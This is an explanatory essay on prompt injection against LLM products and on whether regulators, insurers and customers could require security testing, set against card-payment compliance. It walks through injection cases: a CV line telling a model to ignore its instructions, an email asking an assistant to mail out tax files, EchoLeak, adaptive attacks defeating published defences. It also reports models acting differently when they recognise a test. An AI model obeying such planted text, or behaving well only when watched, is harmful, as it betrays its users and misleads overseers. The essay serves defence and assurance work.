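# How regulators, insurers and customers may come to require security testing of AI products

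## Prompt injection, security tests and three ways a test becomes compulsory

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The attacker gives the model text that makes it act against the wishes of its operator or user. The attacker may type this text into a chat window or leave it in an email, web page or document that the software later reads. No known defence stops the attack completely, but suppliers can test how well a product withstands it, and governments, insurers and customers can require them to do so. How useful such a requirement would be depends on how these products work and what the supplier has to show.

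### Why a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

A large language model (LLM) continues a text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM product is software that runs wholly or partly on such a model, such as an email assistant or a coding tool. At each use, the software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the request calls for into a single text, the prompt, and gives it to the model. An AI agent is an LLM product that also takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or making payments. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that every tool, data source and memory store attached to an agent gives attackers another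 way in.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C illustrates the attack with recruitment software that uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The line may work even though the applicant has no access to the system. This is indirect prompt injection, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types the instructions into the product.

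Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a fragment of a database command into a web form and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine can never treat the input as a command. David C argues that the same fix isn't available for a language model, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating commands from data as a database does. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

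Developers try to mark the difference between trusted instructions and outside material. *SecPO* (2026) describes a common approach, in which the software places outside material in a separate message type and the developer trains the model on simulated attacks so that it learns to follow only the trusted part. An attacker who can write only in the data section can still put imitation markers there. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering, but not as a hard security boundary.

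There is also a mathematical argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector, by the same rule wherever the token came from. The word "send" in the developer's instructions and the word "send" in a stranger's email begin as the same vector. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such vector, or one of the model's later internal states, and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

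P\* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of states lie, from 0 when they have the same distribution to 1 when they do not overlap at all. Only with no overlap does the error fall to zero. Shared vocabulary guarantees some overlap at the first step. For the later states, in which the model has mixed in the surrounding context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it, which is where a sceptic would press. They add that an attacker can encode one request in endlessly many ways, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify that the model treats them all alike.

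Their conclusion applies only to perfect prevention, so it does not rule out a defence that stops nearly every attack. It also does not apply to some designs, including systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately and systems in which ordinary software outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

People who build and attack these products have reached much the same view without relying on the theorem. OpenAI, which sells a browser with a built-in agent, wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem".

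### An email assistant discloses a file

In a hypothetical case based on one that OpenAI describes, an assistant can read a user's mail, open the user's files and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the unread mail. The software fetches the messages and places their text in the prompt, after the user's request. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage asking the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

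The model receives that passage and the user's request as one text. If it treats the passage as a legitimate instruction, it outputs a command to find the documents and then a command to mail them. The surrounding software carries out both because the user has given the assistant permission to open files and send mail. Nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program with wide permissions uses them on behalf of someone who has none. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy because its developer cannot remove the confusion.

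The supplier can filter incoming mail for suspicious passages, though an attacker can always reword them, or train the model to ignore them. It can also make the software ask the user before any mail leaves, or withdraw the sending tool whenever a stranger's text is in the prompt. David C favours this last kind of measure, which reduces the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Such a limit holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, but it makes the assistant less useful, since people buy email assistants partly to deal with mail from strangers. Because several of these defences are outside the model, a test of the model alone would miss much of what determines whether the file gets out. The tester has to attack the product as the customer will use it, with its tools and permissions in place.

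### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely used assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, after about three months of studying how it worked. The startup named the flaw EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when Copilot processed it, Copilot could gather sensitive internal data and expose it to the sender without the employee clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The public vulnerability record, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

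Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which took five months to fix it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw, and that the delay was partly due to its novelty, because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and in May found more security issues around the same vulnerability. Aim held back its findings until 11 June, when Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers had suffered from it.

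By Gruss's account, Microsoft had tried to block this kind of flaw at several points, and the blocks failed. In 2024 the company could have truthfully told a customer that Copilot had defences against such flaws. A test report written just after the April fix would have been out of date within weeks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to use indirect injection against AI agents.

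### What tests, audits and certificates give an outsider

A buyer usually cannot inspect the inner workings of a supplier's product. Security assurance is the evidence that lets the buyer rely on the product anyway. It comes in several forms, which sales documents often fail to distinguish.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a computer system, ending in a written report. NIST's *penetration testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, collects seven definitions, three of which mention that testers work under specific constraints. The NIST control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* gives time, resources and skills as examples. An outsider who reads the report learns only what particular people managed to do to a particular version in, say, two weeks, so a report with no findings doesn't prove that the system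 is secure. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares a test to a health check at the doctor's. The NCSC approves companies to test public bodies and critical infrastructure under its CHECK scheme, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the tester.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the wider practice of attacking a system to find how it fails before a real attacker does. It can be ongoing, and the tester need not report the results to anyone else. OpenAI, for example, trained a language model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then uses that record to revise the injection, and the cycle repeats several times. In one attack found this way, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and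 sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found. This kind of testing is probably more useful to the supplier than an annual penetration test. It is less useful to a customer, because OpenAI described the method and one failure but did not publish how often attacks still succeeded.

An audit compares an organisation's records, practices and systems with stated criteria. It may include a penetration test or only confirm that somebody carried one out. The outsider learns how far the supplier met the criteria, so needs to know what they were.

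An attestation is a signed statement, by the supplier or an auditor, that specified controls exist or work. According to the international standard for such vocabulary, quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, the statement conveys assurance but does not in itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. The standard calls a supplier's attestation of its own product a "declaration". A certificate comes from an independent third party, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that it may relate to products, processes, systems or persons. A certificate for a company's information security management can therefore be genuine even if nobody has tried to inject a prompt into anything the company sells.

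### Law, insurance and contract

Many bodies recommend testing. When the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on AI agents, it listed regular security assessments among the recommendations. The guidance itself contains no penalty for suppliers that ignore them. A test becomes compulsory only if somebody can check that it was done and penalise suppliers that refuse. There are three main ways to arrange this.

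One way a test becomes compulsory is by law. A regulator or an outside body it recognises checks compliance, though many laws let suppliers declare their own compliance and leave the regulator to investigate after something has gone wrong. A supplier that refuses to comply risks fines, an order to withdraw the product or the loss of its licence, and can avoid the requirement only by leaving the market. In British banking, for example, regulators have used a programme of targeted assessments since 2014 to supervise the resilience of financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes the programme as a threat-led penetration testing framework.

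Insurers can also make testing a condition of cover. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price, often checks for testing through questions on the application form. The insurer may review the answers after a loss and can reject the claim if one was false. A supplier that refuses to test may pay more, receive a policy that excludes the risk, or get no cover. It can still sell its product, so the pressure is weaker than that of a law unless customers insist on proof of insurance. If the policyholder is the customer rather than the supplier, the insurer's condition reaches the supplier only if the customer passes it on.

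The third way is for a customer to require the test in a purchase contract. The customer, or someone it appoints, checks compliance. A supplier that refuses loses the sale or, if it has already signed, faces termination or a claim for damages. How much pressure this puts on the supplier depends on who is buying. A small firm can rarely dictate terms to Microsoft, but an industry that adopts one set of terms can bind almost everybody who deals with it. The payment card industry did this with its data security standard, which requires penetration tests on a regular schedule and after system changes, according to LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*.

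### Requiring a process, a test or a result

Any of these routes can carry quite different demands. Suppose a company is buying the email assistant and wants protection against prompt injection. It could require a process:

> The supplier shall maintain a written procedure for testing its product for prompt injection, and shall review that procedure every year.

It could require a test:

> Before each major release, an independent tester shall spend ten working days attempting indirect prompt injection against the product, and the supplier shall give the customer the full report.

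Or it could require a result:

> In the test set out in Annex A, no more than one attempt in 200 shall cause the product to disclose a file to an unauthorised recipient.

A supplier can meet the process clause with a document and the minutes of an annual meeting, even if nobody follows the procedure. The test clause guarantees a real attack and an honest account of it, but a supplier whose assistant gave up the file in nine attempts out of ten would still comply by handing over the report. The customer would at least know, and could walk away. Only the result clause requires the product to resist attacks. It limits the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. How much resistance it requires depends almost entirely on Annex A, which sets the attacks, the number of tries, and whether the tester may adapt an attack after it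 fails. A supplier that chooses easy conditions will get a low rate.

The three demands differ less for SQL injection. It has a known cure, so a customer can reasonably require that a tester find no such flaw, and a competent supplier can deliver that. Prompt injection has no such cure, so no supplier could honestly promise zero successes against every possible attack. A result clause therefore has to state how much failure is acceptable. Few lawyers or regulators will want to put that number in writing, and clauses about processes and tests don't require them to.

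Existing rules for ordinary software show how easily a requirement to run a test can be mistaken for a requirement to fix what it finds. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, a set of rules for software teams at the UK Health Security Agency, scores teams on whether they have completed an initial penetration test. A test that is completed and documented earns green, and one completed without documentation earns amber. The score does not depend on what the testers found. The agency separately tells teams to track and remedy all findings in a timely manner, which is sensible when a finding has a definite remedy. For prompt injection, it is harder to say when a supplier has complied, because a fix that stops the tester's message may not stop the same request in other words.

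## What a prompt-injection test can and cannot show

A limit of one success in 200 attempts means little until somebody defines "attempt" and "success". For an email assistant that can open files and send mail, the tester makes most of these choices before planting the first message, and each can change the result substantially.

### Designing and running a test

The tester starts by choosing the attacker's goal, which should be something anyone can observe, such as a tax document arriving at an outside address. Researchers have sometimes used simpler goals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a defence called StruQ that counts an attack as successful if the model produces a fixed phrase. That is easy to score, but a buyer worried about leaked files learns little from it.

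Next the tester lists the entry points, every place where a stranger's text can reach the model. For the assistant, these include message bodies, attachments and any web page it opens. The attack's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through on-screen windows and buttons without safeguards.

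The tester also decides what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities behind each output, and attackers who see only the output. A stranger attacking a commercial assistant usually sees only the output, but may have read about the assistant's defences. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, their attack succeeded 76% of the time when they did not know the design and 95% when they did.

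The tester sets up the product as the customer will use it, plants the hostile text and gives the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising the mail. A model's output is partly random, so the tester has to repeat each message, because one that fails nine times may work on the tenth. An adaptive tester also rewrites the message after a failure.

Scoring is simple if a program can check the result, such as whether a file arrived. Vaguer goals need judgement, and testers often use another model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues found these automated judges unreliable, because an attack can fool the judge too, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. A good tester also counts how many legitimate tasks the assistant completes, because an assistant that refused to read any email would get a perfect security score but be useless.

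The report should give the attack success rate together with all these conditions. In an invented example, a report covers version 4.2 of a product, with file access and sending switched on. The attacker knew the mail filter's design, could revise each message, and made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Of these 8,000 attempts, 80 succeeded, spread over 12 scenarios. The success rate is 1% if the supplier counts attempts and 30% if it counts scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. Both figures are correct, but a sales document will probably quote the 1%.

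### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The attacker then fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance exceeds 99%. Attempts can take very little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

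A test in which no attack succeeds can put an upper bound on p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, but can't show that p is zero. The tester can set the bound at the value of p that would produce no successes in n trials only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n. For 5,000 trials, the number of simulations behind one certificate under AIUC-1, a scheme that combines testing with insurance, the bound is about 0.06%. If p were 0.06%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

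Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. If they were, a 17.8% success rate for one attempt would rise to 86% by the tenth attempt and to nearly 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate at the 200th was 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, where further attempts added little.

The formula overstated the danger here, but the same clustering makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. If the 5,000 trials consist of 50 messages sent 100 times each, and each message tends to either work every time or fail every time, the test provides about as much evidence as 50 independent trials. The upper bound is then nearer to 3/50, or 6%.

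Even that bound assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. A real attacker can write new attacks and learn from each failure, so p can rise over successive attempts. Repeating old messages, however many times, does not limit how likely a new one is to succeed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much adaptation helps attackers. They tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power and let it revise its messages in response to the results. Against most of the 12 defences, the attacks succeeded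 more than 90% of the time.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change how the prompt presents the user's request and the outside material. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, had success rates as low as 1% against them, but the researchers' adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on sample attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters that screen text for injections, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four.

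The study also included an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case. Two consultants with ten working days would presumably find less.

These rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed against products in use. The researchers tested each defence with a different setup, so a reader can't use the rates to rank the defences. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't. The researchers also acknowledge that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Still, a supplier that had tested Spotlighting only against the fixed attacks could have truthfully reported a rate of about 1%, and the buyer would not have known about the 95% rate.

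Public contests are one way to collect more varied attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, regularly holds competitions in which people try to inject leading models. It has worked with model developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States to turn the entries into a benchmark of 37 scenarios, which cover attempts to steal or destroy data, compromise systems and trigger payments. Gray Swan kept 1,804 contest attacks that transferred well between models. But once in the benchmark, these attacks are a fixed list again. Contestants often tailored their attacks to the models they targeted, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark than models the contestants never saw. Anthropic therefore leaves the targeted models out of its comparison.

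### The results that developers published in 2026

On this benchmark, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and 1.0% of attackers succeeded when allowed 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while the other models may have had some.

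Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports results from Shade, an adaptive attacker that Gray Swan trained to attack coding agents with prompt injections. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. By September it had two versions, and the newer one had been trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results per attempt, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The filter inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

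| Model | Older attacker, no filter | Newer attacker, no filter | Older attacker, with filter | Newer attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 went from 2.68% on the older test to 90.93% on the newer one, although the model had not changed. A customer choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would have picked Opus 5 based on the older test and Fable 5.1, with or without the filter, based on the newer one.

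Reports on Opus 5 had been much more favorable six weeks earlier, in July. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These statements don't conflict with the September table because they concern other tests, but they gave readers little reason to expect a rate of 91%.

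Anthropic calls the newer Shade a "highly permissive" model of an attacker. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is fair when a criminal is probing one company's private system, but weaker for a product on general sale, because the attacker can buy a copy and practise on it unobserved. Aim Security, for example, studied Copilot for about three months before it found EchoLeak.

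With Anthropic's full safeguards on, no browser attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts count as independent, and nearly 3% if only the scenarios do. The result is also limited because testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour by the model itself, "does not establish reliability across settings".

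OpenAI's injection figures also depend heavily on the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results for GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. If a contract set a limit for "prompt injection" without specifying the kind, the supplier could report the lower number. TechRepublic notes that neither figure is the probability of a breach in real use.

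### How quickly a result goes out of date

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and safeguards tested, and suppliers change all four. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the company published the results above. A supplier that kept its assistant on the newest Fable model but tested it once a year would spend most of the year selling an untested version.

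Changes that look unrelated to prompt injection can matter just as much. When a separate cybersecurity filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% in the table therefore almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8. It is still the right number for a customer, who gets the fallback along with the product, but adjusting the cybersecurity filter could change it even if the injection defences stayed the same.

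Testers can be wrong about which configuration they tested. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. Earlier system cards contained the mislabelled results.

Benchmarks also change. In July The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. By then the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and it included the fallback to older models. A customer who compared the two figures without knowing about these changes would conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

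The product's developer or the customer chooses the system prompt and the tools more often than the model's maker does. If a company connects its email assistant to a payment system, it gives attackers a goal that no earlier test of the assistant covered. A requirement to test "before each major release" would not apply to this change, because the supplier has not released anything new.

A model may also resist an injection in a test because the scenario looks artificial, then fail to resist it in a real inbox. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which looked inside the model for signs that it had recognised a test. In 43% of the transcripts, this recognition appeared to shape a choice the model made. The audits tested for misconduct, so the figure doesn't apply directly to injection tests, and cheema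 complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect.

### Testing for a flaw that may never be fixed

This fits David C's view that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. He therefore advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it, to treat it as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to consider not using a language model where that risk is unacceptable. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches from AI products designed without prompt injection in mind.

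If he is right, no test can show that the product is free of the flaw. The falling rates of 2026 are consistent with his view, because he never denied that developers could lower them. The case for testing has to rest on more modest uses.

One use of a prompt-injection test is to compare products. Gray Swan's benchmark puts one model at 1% and others at 24% or more, and a buyer should take a gap of that size into account. But the Shade results show that when two products are fairly close, a different attacker may reverse their order, so a buyer needs results from more than one kind of attack.

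Tests also catch regressions, which are updates that make a product worse. Even a fixed list of attacks is useful for this, because the supplier can run it before and after an update and compare the results. The list loses its value if the supplier trains the model on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. In separate tests of misuse, it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models Anthropic compared, so a good injection result does not show that a model handles misuse well.

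The best reason to require tests is to check what happens after an injection has worked. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject the model has direct access to its tools, and to limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. A tester can therefore issue commands in place of the email assistant's model, without having to fool it first, and see which ones the surrounding software carries out. If the supplier says that the assistant cannot send mail while a stranger's text is in the prompt, the software should block every command to send mail under that condition. If any mail is sent, the software has an ordinary programming error, which the supplier can fix.

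A customer can reasonably demand zero failures on this kind of test, just as for SQL injection. The test also stays valid when the supplier changes the model, provided that the tools and permissions stay the same. But it can't cover every function. Some customers will want an assistant that reads and replies to strangers' messages, so the software has to let it send mail. For such functions, the attack success rate is the only measure left, and somebody has to decide the highest acceptable rate. Engineers call that limit an acceptance criterion, a topic that also comes up in the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity.

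Monitoring is a partial remedy. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a supplier that logs failed tool calls may notice the attack early. A tester could measure this by counting the attempts made before the supplier raises an alarm.

### Whether AI has made testing cheaper

Running a large number of known attacks now takes little time. Plushcap summarises an automated safety test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that took about 30 minutes with Promptfoo, a testing tool. The test covered jailbreaks, and the most effective method raised the rate at which the model produced forbidden content from 4.3% to 78.5%. Nothing suggests that a comparable test of prompt injections would take much longer once the tester has built the scenarios. A supplier could repeat such a test after every update, so the time it takes is not a good reason to test only once a year.

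When Nasr and colleagues used automated search to find new attacks in 2025, it still missed almost a third of the cases that people solved. Shade, a newer automated attacker, succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, which suggests that automation has narrowed the gap with people considerably. But Gray Swan built human insights into Shade and trained it on those 40 scenarios. To do the same for a small supplier's email assistant, somebody would have to recreate the assistant with its tools, define the attacker's goals and train the attacker on them. A half-hour run with a standard tool includes none of that work.

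If a contract requires only "automated adversarial testing", the customer will probably get a cheap test whose attacks don't adapt to the product. To get a more demanding test, the customer has to specify that the attacker must adapt to the product and how much effort the tester must put in.

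## Card payments and SOC 2, where customers required testing by contract

A customer can write a detailed test into a contract only if the supplier has a reason to accept it. Merchants have a strong reason to accept tests required by card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, because a shop that loses access to the networks can't take cards. Individual buyers of online services have less power, but many of them came to ask for the same auditor's report, called SOC 2.

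### How the card standard became binding

In December 2004 Visa released the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of security rules for companies that handle card numbers. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), there was no global benchmark for card data security before then. In 2006 five networks (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard.

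The PCI Security Standards Council writes the rules but doesn't enforce them. Under the current version, the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card networks and banks decide who must comply and who must prove it. They impose these obligations by contract. A bank that wants to serve merchants agrees to the network's rules and passes them on in its contracts with those merchants. Cheney (2010) explains in *Heartland Payment Systems* that a non-bank payment processor needs a sponsoring bank to reach the Visa and Mastercard networks. The network can fine the bank if the merchant or processor doesn't comply, so the bank has a reason to care whether they do.

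Card companies, rather than a government, enforce the payment card security standard. They do this by fining merchants that don't comply or barring them from the networks, subcommittee chairwoman Yvette Clarke said at a 2009 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Smaller businesses could certify their own compliance, while larger ones had to hire a qualified security assessor from an approved company. Clarke put the cost of complying at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants.

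### The penetration-testing rule

Under Requirement 11.4, companies must run penetration tests, in which testers attack the company's own systems. The requirement applies to the cardholder data environment, meaning the people, processes and systems that handle card data, plus any system with unrestricted connections to them. The tests must cover the environment's whole perimeter and its critical systems, from inside and outside the network, and include both application software and network equipment. A vulnerability scan, in which a program looks for known flaws, doesn't count as a penetration test on its own.

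The tester can be an employee or an outside firm, but must be qualified and organisationally independent. The company must test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. The Council lists changes that the company has to consider, including new software, major upgrades, a new route for card data and a change of supplier, but the company decides which are significant. Unlike the "before each major release" clause for the email assistant, the requirement to test after a significant change can apply when the company that runs the system connects a new tool.

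After the test, the company must correct the exploitable weaknesses, in line with its own ranking of risks, and repeat the testing to verify the corrections. The rule therefore combines a process (a written testing method), a test (the yearly attack) and a limited result (dealing with the flaws the tester found), but it sets no pass mark. The Council explains in its guidance that a penetration test "is not truly a 'test'" because nobody can pass or fail it, and that a test with no findings usually reflects badly on the tester.

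The card payment standard covers an AI agent that handles card data or could affect the security of that data, as it would any other software. Whether testers try prompt injection on the agent depends largely on the company's written testing method. The requirement to retest after a fix also suits such an agent poorly, because a repeat test can confirm that a SQL injection flaw is fixed but not that the agent is no longer vulnerable to prompt injection.

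Since 31 March 2025, the card payment standard has required a supplier that hosts several customers on shared systems to give them either evidence of a penetration test, which it may redact, or prompt access to run their own. A buyer of a hosted AI product could ask for the same.

A company that lacks a required control has to fix the problem and have it reassessed. The standard doesn't set fines, and the card networks and banks decide any other consequences.

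### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon, which also sells compliance assessments, has published figures on the standard since 2010. Its main measure comes from interim assessments, done before the formal yearly one. Nearly all the companies had already passed a formal assessment, so the figures show how well they kept their controls in place afterwards. The table gives Verizon's results for the years when version 3 of the standard applied.

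| Year | Companies with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only one company in seven had everything in place, but the average company lacked fewer than one control in twenty. The standard then contained 252 detailed requirements, and a company that missed just one, for example by letting an inventory go out of date, was not counted in the first column.

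The fall in 2023 is also less certain than it looks. Verizon thinks the extra work of moving to version 4 probably contributed. The sample was small, judging by the percentages, which fit about 65 assessment reports in 2023 and about 35 in 2022. The reports came from six assessment companies, and Verizon doesn't know what share of all assessments they represent. An earlier edition, reported by Digital Transactions, found that 80% of companies failed the interim assessment, so the 2023 fall may be largely a return to earlier levels.

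Testing is a much more consistent weakness. In every year from 2014 to 2023, the requirement to test systems regularly had the lowest rate of full compliance of all twelve main requirements. In 2023, about a third of companies fell short on penetration testing, and about 15% failed the check that they had corrected the exploitable flaws and tested again.

These companies had contracts that required the tests and faced fines for skipping them. Fewer companies would presumably comply with a recommendation to test AI products if no contract or fine enforced it.

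### Breaches at companies with certificates

Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor with more than 250,000 merchant clients, had a flaw in a web form written around 2001. In late 2007, attackers used SQL injection on the form to enter the corporate network. They hid for almost six months while looking for a way into the separate payment network, then installed a program there that copied card data in transit. Up to 130 million cards were reportedly stolen, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Heartland Security Breach*.

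Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said that approved assessors had certified the company several times while the flaw was there. Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) dates one of those certifications to April 2008. The intruders were probably already in the corporate network by then, according to Cheney's account of the attack.

A Visa speaker quoted in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* (2009) agreed that Heartland had validated its compliance, but blamed the breach on a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". Visa took Heartland off its public list of compliant providers and put it on probation, with stricter assessments and monitoring. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009) reported that Visa also announced fines for the sponsoring banks. Heartland could keep processing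 payments, and Visa relisted it in May 2009. According to Bank Systems & Technology, Heartland spent more than $32 million on legal fees, investigations, settlements and reserves for possible fines, and lost half its market value soon after the breach.

Visa's reply is partly fair. The standard requires controls to work all year, but an assessment checks them at one point in time, and Verizon's figures show how often they lapse between assessments. Heartland may well have let some lapse after April 2008. But the flaw that let the attackers in was years older than that certificate. Either the assessors missed a flaw they should have found, or the web form was outside their assessment, or a company could meet the standard despite such a flaw. In all three cases, a bank relying on the certificate was badly served. Carr, who had an obvious interest in blaming the audits, concluded that auditors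 need a wide scope, because the attackers had reached the payment network through another network.

The security consultant Rich Mogull saw a further problem with the reply. He told SC Magazine that compliant companies never seem to suffer breaches, because the industry finds certified companies non-compliant after they are breached. If this always happens, compliant companies will have a perfect record even if the standard does little to prevent breaches.

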